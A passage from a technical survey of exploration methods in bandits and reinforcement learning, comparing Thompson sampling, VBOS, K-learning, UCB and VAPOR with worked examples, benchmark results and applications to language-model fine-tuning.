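VBOS explores more than Thompson sampling in all three cases. Thompson sampling's exact regulariser, $\sigma\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))$, peaks when the probability $q$ of pulling U is one half. VBOS replaces it with $\sigma q\sqrt{-2\log q}$, which is larger and peaks at $q \approx 0.607$. If U and K had equal posterior means, a Thompson sampling agent would split its pulls evenly, while a VBOS agent would pull U 60.7% of the time.

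Whether that is an improvement depends on the belief. In the first round, the squared-regret policy of Qu and colleagues pulls U with probability 0.396, which is closer to VBOS than to Thompson sampling. After a reward of −1, the squared-regret policy pulls U with probability only 0.025, and VBOS pulls it six times as often. After a reward of 2, VBOS still pulls K with probability 0.22 and learns nothing from those pulls, a weakness it shares with Thompson sampling.

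The advantage of VBOS over an ordinary entropy bonus is clearer with three arms. In the earlier example with two well-tested arms and a third that the agent has tried only five times, Thompson sampling's probabilities were 0.82, 0 and 0.18. VBOS gives 0.71, practically 0 and 0.29 if we treat the posteriors as normal. It can rule out arm 2 and still try arm 3, although their posterior means are close, because each arm has its own temperature.

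VBOS also solves the bandit with one unknown action and 99 known ones. Its policy tries the unknown action with probability about 0.54, however many useless actions there are. The calculation has to use the bound for a two-valued belief, because the formula for normally distributed beliefs would overstate how good the unknown action could be.

Thompson sampling requires a random draw from the posterior, whereas VBOS requires the posterior average of $\exp(\theta/\tau)$, or an upper bound on it, which is sometimes easier to get. VBOS also gives the agent explicit choice probabilities, which O'Donoghue and Lattimore suggest could help with safety constraints or with allocating a budget. It also provides an upper bound on the value of the best arm.

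They add that the agent could multiply the bonus by a number other than 1, for example when there are more arms than rounds. Halving the bonus in the first round of the running example lowers the probability of pulling U from 0.440 to 0.270. The probability of pulling an arm whose value is still uncertain never reaches zero, because the factor $\sqrt{-2\log\pi_a}$ in the bonus grows without limit as $\pi_a$ shrinks.

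Searching for $v$ requires computing a probability for every arm, which is feasible for a thousand arms but not when the arms are all the texts a language model could write. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) therefore treats the language model as the policy and trains it by gradient ascent on the same objective. A trained model only approximates the maximiser, but any policy whose objective value is at least the expected maximum still has a regret bound that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$.

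### One temperature for every arm

K-learning is VBOS with the constraint that all arms share one temperature $\tau$. With normal posteriors, the agent gives each arm the score $\mu_a + \sigma_a^2/(2\tau)$ and chooses by softmax over the scores at the same temperature. Lowering $\tau$ makes the agent more optimistic about uncertain arms and makes its choice less random for given scores.

O'Donoghue gave two ways to set the temperature $\tau$ in the paper that introduced K-learning. One is a fixed schedule that falls roughly as $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ with the round number $t$. The other is to choose the $\tau$ that minimises the bound on the expected maximum, $\tau\log\sum_a\exp(\text{score}_a/\tau)$, in each round. Both have a regret guarantee, and the second tends to work better in practice. It also depends only on the agent's current beliefs, so the agent doesn't need to count rounds.

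Minimising the bound in the running example gives a temperature of 0.663. The score of U is then 0.754 and the score of K is 0.5, and the softmax probability of pulling U is 0.594. The three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Probability of U | Expected reward | Bonus | Bound on the expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.473 | 0.819 |
| VBOS | 0.440 | 0.280 | 0.564 | 0.844 |
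| K-learning | 0.594 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 1.099 |

K-learning has the loosest bound because it also counts K's share of the entropy, even though the agent knows K's reward exactly. The extra entropy lowers the temperature from 0.781 for U under VBOS to a shared 0.663, which raises U's optimism bonus from 0.640 to 0.754.

The equal split survives in a weaker form. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, computes how the bound changes with the temperature. In the bandit case the rate of change is

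$$H(\pi) - \sum_a\pi_a\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Setting this to zero makes the total optimism equal to the total entropy term, and both are 0.448 in the example. In VBOS the two are equal for each arm, but in K-learning they are equal only after averaging over the policy.

O'Donoghue also describes K-learning as a game between two players. One picks the policy to maximise the optimistic, entropy-regularised reward, and the other picks the temperature to minimise it, which limits the optimism. For any policy and temperature, the regret of a round is at most the total bonus plus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy to the K-learning policy. If an agent only approximates K-learning, for example because a neural network represents its policy, the error therefore adds to this regret bound in proportion to the divergence.

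The K-learning bound also limits how far the K-learning policy can be from Thompson sampling. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that the bound exceeds the expected maximum by at least $\tau$ times the divergence from Thompson sampling's probabilities to the K-learning policy. In the example the excess is 0.401, so the divergence is at most 0.60, and its actual value is 0.17. This divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an arm that might be best, so a finite limit means that K-learning always gives such an arm some probability. The reverse divergence, which most variational methods minimise, allows a policy to give the arm zero probability.

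The shared temperature does more harm when some arms are well tested. In the three-armed example, K-learning's best temperature is about 0.091 and its probabilities are about 0.48, 0.05 and 0.46. It therefore pulls arm 2 about one time in twenty, even though the agent is almost certain that arm 2 is worse than arm 1. VBOS and K-learning have essentially the same regret bound, but O'Donoghue and Lattimore warn that the difference in temperatures can matter a lot in practice. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends the separate temperatures to reinforcement learning with a method called VAPOR.

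### A confidence bound that needs no schedule

The bonus $\sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}$ already has the form of a UCB score, with $\sqrt{-2\log p}$ in place of the multiplier $c$. The Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity strays far above its mean, makes the link exact. For a normal posterior and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\theta_a > \mu_a + \sigma_a\sqrt{-2\log\delta}\big) \le \delta.$$

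The designer of a UCB algorithm picks $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the true mean lies above the bound. Usually $\delta$ falls over time, and O'Donoghue and Lattimore note that a lot of work goes into tuning that schedule. In VBOS, $\delta$ for each arm is the probability $\pi_a$ with which the agent pulls it. The multiplier is 1.18 for an arm pulled half the time and 3.03 for one pulled 1% of the time, so the arms the agent pulls least get the largest multipliers.

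Raising the multiplier of an arm with a low estimate is sensible because the estimate may be low only through bad luck. After a reward of −1 from U, a UCB agent with a fixed multiplier of 1 would abandon that arm, but VBOS raises U's multiplier from 1.281 to 1.932 without using the round number. More sophisticated UCB methods, such as KL-UCB+, also give larger bonuses to arms that the agent has rarely pulled.

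VBOS still differs from UCB in how the agent uses the bounds. In the first round, U's upper bound is 1.281 and K's is 0.5, so a UCB agent with those bounds would certainly pull U. The VBOS agent pulls K 56% of the time, because U's bound depends on how often the agent pulls it. If the agent pulled U every time, $\delta$ would be 1 and its bonus would be zero.

The Chernoff inequality is loose here too. The posterior probability that U's mean is above 1.281 is 0.100, while the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.440.

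### Low regret without the bound

Thompson sampling satisfies the bound but doesn't maximise it. In the running example, its value of $G$ is 0.819, and another policy reaches 0.844. Maximising reward plus this bonus can't explain why Thompson sampling gives U 30.9% of pulls, since an agent that did so would pull U 44% of the time. With two arms, Thompson sampling exactly optimises a different objective, the squared regret plus the covariance penalty that Qu and colleagues found. Tarbouriech and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe exploration in Thompson sampling as "stochastic optimism" and reserve the combination of explicit optimism and entropy regularisation for their own variational method.

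O'Donoghue and Lattimore point out that membership in the optimistic set is sufficient for low regret but not necessary, and UCB is an example. A UCB agent pulls one arm with probability 1, and the bonus for a probability of 1 is zero, so its $G$ is just that arm's posterior mean. That mean is below the expected maximum whenever the agent is unsure which arm is best. UCB is outside the set in every such round, yet its regret guarantees are as good as those for Thompson sampling.

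The squared-regret policy of Qu and colleagues is another example. After a reward of 2 from U, it always pulls U, but a policy in the set must pull U with a probability between about 0.418 and 0.989. The condition therefore wastes some pulls on K in that round.

The set is also defined one round at a time. A policy qualifies if it is optimistic enough given the current beliefs, regardless of what the agent would learn from a pull. Learning enters only in the proof of the regret bound, which uses the fact that each pull of an arm reduces that arm's variance. This works for separate arms because pulling the arm the agent is optimistic about always gives it information about that arm. In zero-sum games and constrained bandits, this can fail for Thompson sampling, whose policy may also fall outside the corresponding optimistic set.

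## The two mechanisms in reinforcement learning

In a bandit, pulling an uncertain arm always gives the agent information about that arm. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the agent's situation, and the reward it is unsure about may be many actions away. An agent that is optimistic about a distant reward will plan a whole route to it, whereas one that only randomises its individual choices will almost always leave that route before reaching the reward.

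### States, episodes and deep exploration

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which gives it a reward and moves it to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and each new state depend only on the current state and action. Here we assume that an episode lasts $L$ steps and that the agent then returns to the start, keeping what it has learned. A policy now needs action probabilities for every state, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference in value between the best policy and the agent's policy.

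Deep exploration means choosing a series of actions for what the agent will learn at the end, even if the early actions teach it nothing. Most practical systems don't do this. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that deep reinforcement learning still relies largely on changing actions at random, independently at each step. The time such an agent takes to find a reward can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

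### A chain with one uncertain reward

Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of $L$ states. The agent starts at the left end. In every state except the last, it can move right for a tiny penalty or leave the chain and receive zero reward for the rest of the episode. The last state always gives a reward of +1 or always gives −1, so a single visit reveals which. Before that visit, the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The penalties for walking the whole chain add up to much less than 1, so the best policy is to walk to the end if the reward is +1 and to leave at once if it is −1.

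Soft Q-learning extends the softmax policy to sequences of actions. It applies a softmax to the estimated long-run values of the actions, which include the entropy of later choices. In the chain, the average reward at the far end is 0 and the penalty for each step is almost 0, so the two actions look about equally good, and Tarbouriech and colleagues have the agent go right with probability one half in every state. The agent must go right 19 times in a row to reach the end of a 20-state chain, which has a chance of one in 524,288, and each extra state doubles the expected wait.

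A Thompson sampling agent draws one complete environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it for the whole episode. In half of the episodes it draws the environment with the +1 reward and walks straight to the end, so it gets there in two episodes on average, however long the chain is.

| Rule | Goes right in the first state | Goes right in later states | Expected episodes to reach the end, 20 states |
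|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 524,000 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw in every state | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 524,000 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| VAPOR (described below) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible learner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why the agent has to keep the same draw from state to state. In any one state, the probability that going right is the best action is one half, so an agent that matches this probability afresh in each state goes right half the time, as soft Q-learning does. But walking ten states and then leaving isn't the best policy in any environment the agent considers possible. Reaching the tenth state only makes sense if the reward is +1, and in that case the agent should carry on.

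The right quantity is therefore the probability that an action is best, given that all the agent's earlier actions in the episode were best. For going right, this is 0.5 in the first state and 1 in every later state. An agent that draws one environment per episode automatically acts with these conditional probabilities, because it chooses every action under the same hypothesis.

Thompson sampling is still not optimal when it keeps the draw. If the reward is +1, the agent's first visit comes one episode late on average, which adds about 1 to its regret. If the reward is −1, the visit that reveals this adds 1. Its Bayesian regret is therefore about 1, compared with about 0.5 for the best possible learner, which goes to the end in the first episode.

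Entropy bonuses can also go wrong when the agent returns to the same state. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, describes a state with two actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state with probability $\rho$, otherwise ending the episode. At a temperature of 1 and with $\rho = 0$, an entropy-regularised agent picks the zero-reward action with probability 0.269, the ordinary softmax value. With $\rho = 0.9$, solving Tolpin's equation gives a probability of 0.778, because each return lets the agent make another random choice and collect another entropy bonus. Tolpin instead proposes a distribution over whole deterministic policies, with each policy weighted by the exponential of its expected return. An agent that draws one policy and keeps it picks the zero-reward action with probability 0.269 for any $\rho$.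 The two approaches are equivalent in a one-step bandit.

### Which steps lie on the best path

VAPOR extends the single-choice bound from arms to paths. Let $p_l(s,a)$ be the posterior probability that the best policy passes through state $s$ at step $l$ and takes action $a$ there. In the chain, $p$ is 0.5 for going right in every state, 0.5 for leaving in the first state and 0 for leaving later. Dividing $p_l(s,a)$ by its sum over the actions in $s$ gives the conditional probabilities above.

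Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling matches these probabilities too. If the agent knows how actions lead to new states, its average chance of visiting state $s$ at step $l$ and taking action $a$ is exactly $p_l(s,a)$. The expected value of the best policy also splits up as the expected maximum did for arms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best policy}] = \sum_{l,s,a} p_l(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_l(s,a) \mid (s,a) \text{ is on the best path at step } l\big],$$

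where $r_l(s,a)$ is the mean reward. For normal beliefs, the bound for arms carries over, so the conditional expectation is at most $\bar r + \sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the reward's posterior mean and standard deviation.

VAPOR chooses the visiting probabilities $\lambda_l(s,a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_{l,s,a}\lambda_l(s,a)\Big(\bar r_l(s,a) + \sigma_l(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda_l(s,a)}\Big).$$

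The chance of being in a state must equal the total chance of arriving there from the previous step. This constraint makes the exploration deep, because the agent can collect the bonus for an uncertain reward 19 steps away only if it also gives enough probability to every step on the way. The objective is concave, so a standard solver finds the global maximum. With a single step, the method reduces to the bandit version.

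Tarbouriech and colleagues list VAPOR as going right for certain in the chain's first state, which needs a small correction. Only the last state has an uncertain reward, so if the agent reaches it with probability $q$, the objective is about $q\sqrt{-2\log q}$, which peaks at $q = 0.607$. The agent would then go right in the first state 61% of the time, always continue right after that, and need about 1.6 episodes to reach the last state. This is still fewer than Thompson sampling's two, and it doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

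As in the bandit case, the square root combines optimism and entropy at the best temperature. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game like the one for K-learning. The policy player picks $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of expected reward, optimism and weighted entropy. The temperature player tries to minimise that sum, but here it picks a separate temperature for each state and action.

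The entropy in this game is measured over visits to states and actions, whereas the usual bonus rewards randomness within each state. The game's entropy has zero weight wherever the agent already knows the reward. In the chain, a VAPOR agent therefore gains nothing from choosing actions at random along the way, while an ordinary entropy bonus rewards it for doing so in every state.

So far the agent knows where its actions lead. When it doesn't, Tarbouriech and colleagues convert that ignorance into extra uncertainty about rewards. They replace the unknown transition probabilities with their posterior means and use the enlarged variance

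$$\hat\sigma^2 = 3.6^2\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(L-l)^2}{\text{observations of this action, including the prior's}}.$$

The second term is largest early in the episode, because uncertainty about where an action leads affects all later rewards. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the bound on Bayesian regret then grows as $L\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best known bounds for Thompson sampling and K-learning under the same assumptions, which include independent priors for the rewards and a Dirichlet prior for the transitions. It is a factor of about $\sqrt{L}$ above the theoretical minimum.

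### Random optimism and explicit optimism

Thompson sampling and VAPOR aim at the same visiting probabilities by different means. A Thompson sampling agent varies its behaviour by drawing a different environment in each episode, and it is optimistic only when the draw is favourable. A VAPOR agent adds an optimism bonus in every episode and varies its behaviour through the entropy term. It can choose randomly within an episode without wandering off course, because its probabilities in each state account for how it got there.

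To compare Thompson sampling with VAPOR, Tarbouriech and colleagues built 10-by-10 grids with random rewards and known transitions, and averaged the state visits of 1,000 Thompson samples on each. On all three grids they display, the maps of these averages looked much like those from a single VAPOR solution.

Like VBOS, VAPOR gives the agent explicit probabilities, while a Thompson sampling agent would have to estimate them from many draws. Thompson sampling also needs a model of the environment to draw from, which takes too much computation in large problems. But VAPOR's optimisation problem grows with the number of states, actions and steps, so the exact method doesn't scale either. Tarbouriech and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their approximation is better than approximate posterior samples that take little computation.

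### VAPOR-lite

For neural networks they use a looser version, VAPOR-lite. The entropy of visits is the sum of the entropy of the choices in each state and the entropy of which states the agent reaches. The second part is hard to optimise in large problems, so VAPOR-lite drops it. It also sets each temperature equal to the uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ instead of searching for the best one. The agent then maximises its expected reward with a bonus for each action of

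$$\hat\sigma(s,a)\,\big(1 - \log\pi(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The 1 is optimism and the logarithm is entropy. Both vanish as the agent becomes certain, unlike an ordinary entropy bonus.

VAPOR-lite's shortcuts increase exploration. In the two-armed running example, it would pull U with probability 0.607, compared with 0.440 for the exact bound and 0.309 for Thompson sampling. VAPOR-lite's regret guarantee is still of the same order as VAPOR's if uncertainty is scaled correctly over time.

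### Results on DeepSea and Atari

DeepSea is a standard test of deep exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $L \times L$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/L$, and the only reward is 1 in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random needs about a million episodes to find the reward when $L = 20$.

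Tarbouriech and colleagues compared exact VAPOR with Thompson sampling, K-learning and a method that adds random noise to rewards, averaging over 10 seeds. They measured learning time as the first episode by which the agent had found the reward in at least 10% of its episodes. VAPOR had the shortest learning time as the grid grew.

In a second test, a neural network received the agent's position as input. Actor-critic agents without special exploration and soft Q-learning solve this version only up to a depth of about 14, and earlier exploration methods reach about 50. VAPOR-lite solved grids of depth 100 within 40,000 episodes. It used an uncertainty scale of 3.0 on these grids and 0.005 on Atari, a 600-fold difference, so the size of the bonus still needed tuning.

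The Atari test used 57 video games with 5 seeds each. The base agent was an actor-critic that learned from both new and stored experience. The uncertainty estimate $\hat\sigma$ was the standard deviation of immediate-reward predictions from ten separate network heads. The measure was the median score across games relative to human players. VAPOR-lite reached the base agent's peak score in about half as many frames of play. It reached the peak score of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many. The gains were especially large in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*.

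That comparison changes the optimism and the entropy together. To separate them, Tarbouriech and colleagues gave every agent the optimism bonus and changed only the entropy term. They compared no entropy, a fixed entropy bonus, a single temperature tuned during training, and VAPOR-lite's separate weight for every state and action. The separate weights did best, which supports the claim that entropy helps more when it is weighted by the agent's uncertainty. They ran no matching test of weighted entropy without the optimism bonus, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each mechanism contributes.

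A smaller experiment without any rewards supports the same conclusion. In a four-room grid, an agent that maximised the entropy of its visits covered every state and action sooner when the entropy counted only those it had not yet tried.

These results date from 2023, and the Atari agent was simple even for its time, lacking a learned model of the game and other features of the strongest agents. *EVaDE* (2025), which approximates Thompson sampling with random noise inside a learned reward model, tests on a version of Atari limited to 100,000 interactions. The top scores it cites there come from EfficientZero, which combines tree search with several general improvements to learning. Better exploration is therefore only one way to raise Atari scores.

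### Optimism without sampling

Several later methods still reward uncertainty but combine it differently with randomness. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) gives the agent two bonuses, one for the entropy of its choices and one for the information it expects to gain, each with its own temperature. Setting the information bonus's temperature to zero gives ordinary entropy regularisation.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, drop both sampling and entropy. Their agent plans with the average environment under its posterior but changes the rewards. If $\mathcal{E}$ is its uncertainty about an action and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is the largest possible uncertainty, the reward becomes

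$$\Big(1 - \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}\Big)\,\bar r + \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}\,\mathcal{E}.$$

The usual optimistic approach adds a bonus to the estimated reward, even if that estimate comes from almost no data. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.1 and 0.8, and both have an uncertainty of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Adding the uncertainty gives scores of 1.0 and 1.7, so the second action still looks much better because of unreliable estimates. EUBRL gives 0.82 and 0.89, so the agent sees almost equal value in trying either action. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the EUBRL scores are 0.10 and 0.73, close to the estimates.

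Ma and Lee prove regret bounds that match the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors over a long enough run, for a broad class of priors. They also construct a two-armed bandit in which the prior is wrong and its initial uncertainty is too low, so the agent is likely to keep pulling the worse arm indefinitely.

In Ma and Lee's DeepSea test, with 20 seeds per grid size, EUBRL solved larger grids more reliably than the other methods. In a noisy version with a competing source of reward, one setting of EUBRL solved the task in every run. Thompson sampling scaled poorly even without noise. They suggest that it samples too often, which causes unnecessary exploration near the end of learning.

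This seems to conflict with the earlier DeepSea result, in which Thompson sampling succeeded at deep exploration, but the tests define success differently. Ma and Lee count a run as successful only if the agent follows the optimal policy exactly for several episodes in a row, within a limit of $50N$ episodes on a grid of side $N$. A Thompson sampling agent keeps trying other policies as long as they might be better, so it has difficulty meeting this standard. Ma and Lee also did not include VAPOR in their comparison.

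In the second test, LazyChain, the agent starts in the middle of a chain and loses 1 point for each move but nothing for standing still. The reward at the left end only just offsets the moves needed to reach it, and the reward at the right end is about twice as large. EUBRL again did best, even when a fifth of the moves went the wrong way. On an older five-state problem with 500 seeds, it earned 3,473 in 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling. But a 2012 method that adds a variance bonus earned 3,465, so the new reward formula made little difference on that problem.

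All these tests use small tables of states. With neural networks, the hard part is getting a usable estimate of uncertainty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found three separate failures:

- The estimated uncertainty can collapse in regions where the agent has no data.
- The random functions that represent uncertainty leak into the reward signal as noise.
- The network gradually loses its ability to learn, because the target changes as the agent explores.

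DEVOTE trains one policy to maximise the estimated value and another to maximise an optimistic value, and uses the second to collect data. An earlier version passed positive and negative random errors back through time, which preserves the full distribution over value functions that Thompson sampling needs. Passing back only the size of each error led to much better exploration. This is evidence that explicit optimism works better than random optimism in large networks, though DEVOTE's policies also keep an ordinary entropy bonus.

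Papers such as *Delightful Exploration* (2026) still use DeepSea as a benchmark. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) uses it to test whether a single network can replace an ensemble, at depths of up to 50. An established ensemble method with 20 networks and 20 fixed random ones takes about 5,200 episodes at depth 20 in that test.

### One sampled model for a whole answer

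A language model writing an answer is in a similar position to the agent in the chain. It chooses hundreds of tokens and gets feedback only at the end on whether the answer is right. Raising the temperature makes each choice more random but doesn't change which token is most likely.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) instead adds random noise to the model's weights. The noise is drawn from an approximate posterior that training updates, and each noisy model writes whole answers. This resembles Thompson sampling with one draw per episode, although the model still samples its tokens at random.

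They trained two 7-billion-parameter models and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the same number of training answers for every method:

| Training method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| With an entropy bonus | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| One set of noisy weights per step | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Four sets, compared on the same question | 44.0% | 46.9% |

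The standard errors are about half a percentage point or less, so the gain from four sets is modest. The entropy bonus didn't help in either case. A single noisy model helped in only one, which suggests the benefit comes mainly from comparing different models' answers.

### A penalty that cancels the bonus

Optimism can also disappear when combined with a regulariser. In training from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the language model then maximises that reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference model. Subtracting this divergence amounts to adding an entropy bonus and a preference for responses that the reference model would write.

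To encourage exploration, some researchers also train the reward model to be optimistic. They add a bonus equal to the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve, hoping that this raises the reward of untested responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the final policy. For a single prompt, the argument is short:

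1. Given a reward $r(y)$ for each response $y$ and reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the best policy is $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Its penalised reward is $\beta\log Z$, so this is the bonus.
2. Human comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the fit to the data nor the policy, so we can choose the constant that gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$.
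3. With this reward, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \sum_y\pi(y) = 1$. The bonus is $\beta\log 1 = 0$ for every policy.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy moves to 0.6 and 0.4. The bonus is $\log(0.9 \times 0.667 + 0.1 \times 4) = \log 1 = 0$. It would also be 0 if the policy never chose the second response.

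Other common divergences give a worse result, because the bonus pushes the policy back towards the reference model. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind often worked anyway, because approximations in the methods' code departed from the theory.

Their fix makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model, so that it offsets the penalty. In its simplest form, the bonus lowers the policy's probability of responses that the reference model often writes, and training applies it only to responses that lost a comparison.

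With the KL penalty, the cancelled bonus gave the same win rates against the starting model as no bonus, 78.4% for a Mistral model and 73.1% for a Llama model. The three repaired versions reached 79.7% to 81.0% for Mistral and 74.3% to 75.0% for Llama. The improvement was larger for a Qwen model trained on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. On three standard mathematics benchmarks, it solved an average of 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 tries without the bonus, and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the repaired versions.

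The responses became only slightly more varied: the proportion of distinct word pairs was 0.270 without the bonus and between 0.269 and 0.274 with it. The repaired bonus also encourages exploring responses that the reference model rarely generates. A response can be rare because nobody has tested it or because it is nonsense, and unlike the uncertainty weights in VAPOR-lite, the bonus doesn't distinguish between the two.

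## Where Thompson sampling explores badly

The regret bounds for Thompson sampling rely on high-regret choices being informative, which no longer holds if someone else controls what the agent sees.

### An opponent who hides the answer

In a zero-sum matrix game, one player picks a row of a table while the other picks a column, and the row player pays the column player the amount in that cell. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, study an agent that plays the same game repeatedly without knowing the whole table. In their counterexample, the agent picks the column:

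| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $r$ | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knows every entry of the payoff matrix except $r$, which it believes is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If $r = 1$, column 1 always gives the agent a higher payoff than column 2, so the agent should always pick it. The opponent's best reply is row 2, which gives a payoff of 0. If $r = -1$, the agent loses 1 whenever the row and column numbers match, so its best strategy is to pick each column with equal probability, and it loses 0.5 on average.

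A Thompson sampling agent draws a value of $r$, solves the game for that value and plays the solution. It therefore plays column 1 in half the rounds and tosses a coin to choose a column in the other half. Suppose $r$ is 1, and the opponent knows this and always plays row 2. The agent then loses 1 when it plays column 2 and nothing when it plays column 1, so it loses 0.5 on average in each coin-toss round and 0.25 per round overall. (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, who reuse the example, give the loss in a coin-toss round as 1/4, but the table gives 1/2.) Since the opponent never plays row 1, the agent never sees $r$, its beliefs never change, and it keeps losing at this rate however long it plays.

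An agent that always assumes $r = 1$ loses nothing against this opponent. If the assumption is wrong, the opponent can gain from it only by playing row 1, which reveals $r$. UCB and K-learning are optimistic in every round. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, in a game with $m$ rows and $k$ columns, the regret of both algorithms over $n$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{mkn}$ against any opponent, up to logarithmic factors. An informed opponent gains against Thompson sampling in the rounds when the sampled value of $r$ is too low. The coin toss is also outside the optimistic set, because its bound of −0.5 is below the game's expected value of −0.25.

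O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on random games with 10 columns and 5 rows, over 1,000 rounds and 100 runs. The opponent knew both the table and the agent's probabilities, and always chose the row that was worst for the agent:

| Rule | Average reward | Rounds with a negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.027 | 37.4% |
| UCB | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.421 | 5.1% |

O'Donoghue and Lattimore extended VBOS to games and tested it on a 50-by-50 game with 8 seeds, drawing the entries of the payoff table from a standard normal distribution. VBOS had the lowest regret, closely followed by K-learning, both when the opponent used the same algorithm and when the opponent knew the payoff table. Thompson sampling did moderately well against a copy of itself and very badly against the informed opponent.

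In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) explain why Thompson sampling can work without such an opponent. In their setting, one learner controls both players and uses a single posterior draw for both. In the example above, whenever that draw has $r = -1$, both players toss coins, so they land on $r$ a quarter of the time and learn its value. Abe and colleagues measure how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best replies. If the game has only one equilibrium, the sum of this gain over all rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, and no faster than $\log n$ if neither player randomises at that equilibrium.

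### Constraints the agent must learn

In a constrained bandit, each arm has an unknown mean reward and other unknown means that must satisfy limits on average. For example, a doctor may want the most effective mix of treatments with acceptable side effects. O'Donoghue and Lattimore treat this as a game in which an opponent sets a penalty for breaking each limit.

The test had 50 arms and 25 constraints, with 8 seeds. The means came from a normal distribution centred at −0.15, which makes it harder to find a policy that satisfies every constraint. The regret of VBOS and K-learning grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and their constraint violations fell towards zero. Thompson sampling's regret appeared to grow linearly, and its violations fell for a while and then levelled off above zero.

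One probable cause of poor exploration is that a good policy has to appear to satisfy every constraint in the same draw. If the best policy only just satisfies ten constraints, and independent draws make each one look satisfied half the time, all ten look satisfied in about one draw in 1,024. Gangrade and Saligrama note in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) that existing analyses of independent noise give regret bounds that grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

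One repair for Thompson sampling with constraints adds a random vector to the estimated reward weights and subtracts the same vector from the estimated weights of every constraint, where a lower total is safer. A draw that favours the best action then makes it look both more rewarding and safer, and this happens with a fixed probability however many constraints there are. The agent also draws several times per round and keeps the draw with the highest value. With $d$ features and $n$ rounds, regret and total violation are then each at most of order $\sqrt{d^3 n}$, up to logarithmic factors. An agent that must never break a constraint needs to know one safe action in advance, and it scales its choices back towards that action.

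### Draws from a slightly wrong posterior

With complicated models the agent can't draw from the exact posterior, so it draws from an approximation. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that a small error in every round can make regret grow linearly. How this happens depends on how we measure the error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior $\Pi$ to the approximation $Q$, written $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, averages the log-ratio of their densities over $\Pi$. The reverse, $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, averages over $Q$.

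Suppose the posterior is almost certain that arm 1 is better, and $Q$ moves 1% of the probability to cases where arm 2 is better. The divergence $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is then at most $\log(1/0.99)$, about 0.01, because the posterior gives those cases almost no probability. But the agent pulls arm 2 in at least 1% of rounds, however much data it collects. If arm 2 is worse by 0.1, the agent loses about 1,000 in reward over a million rounds.

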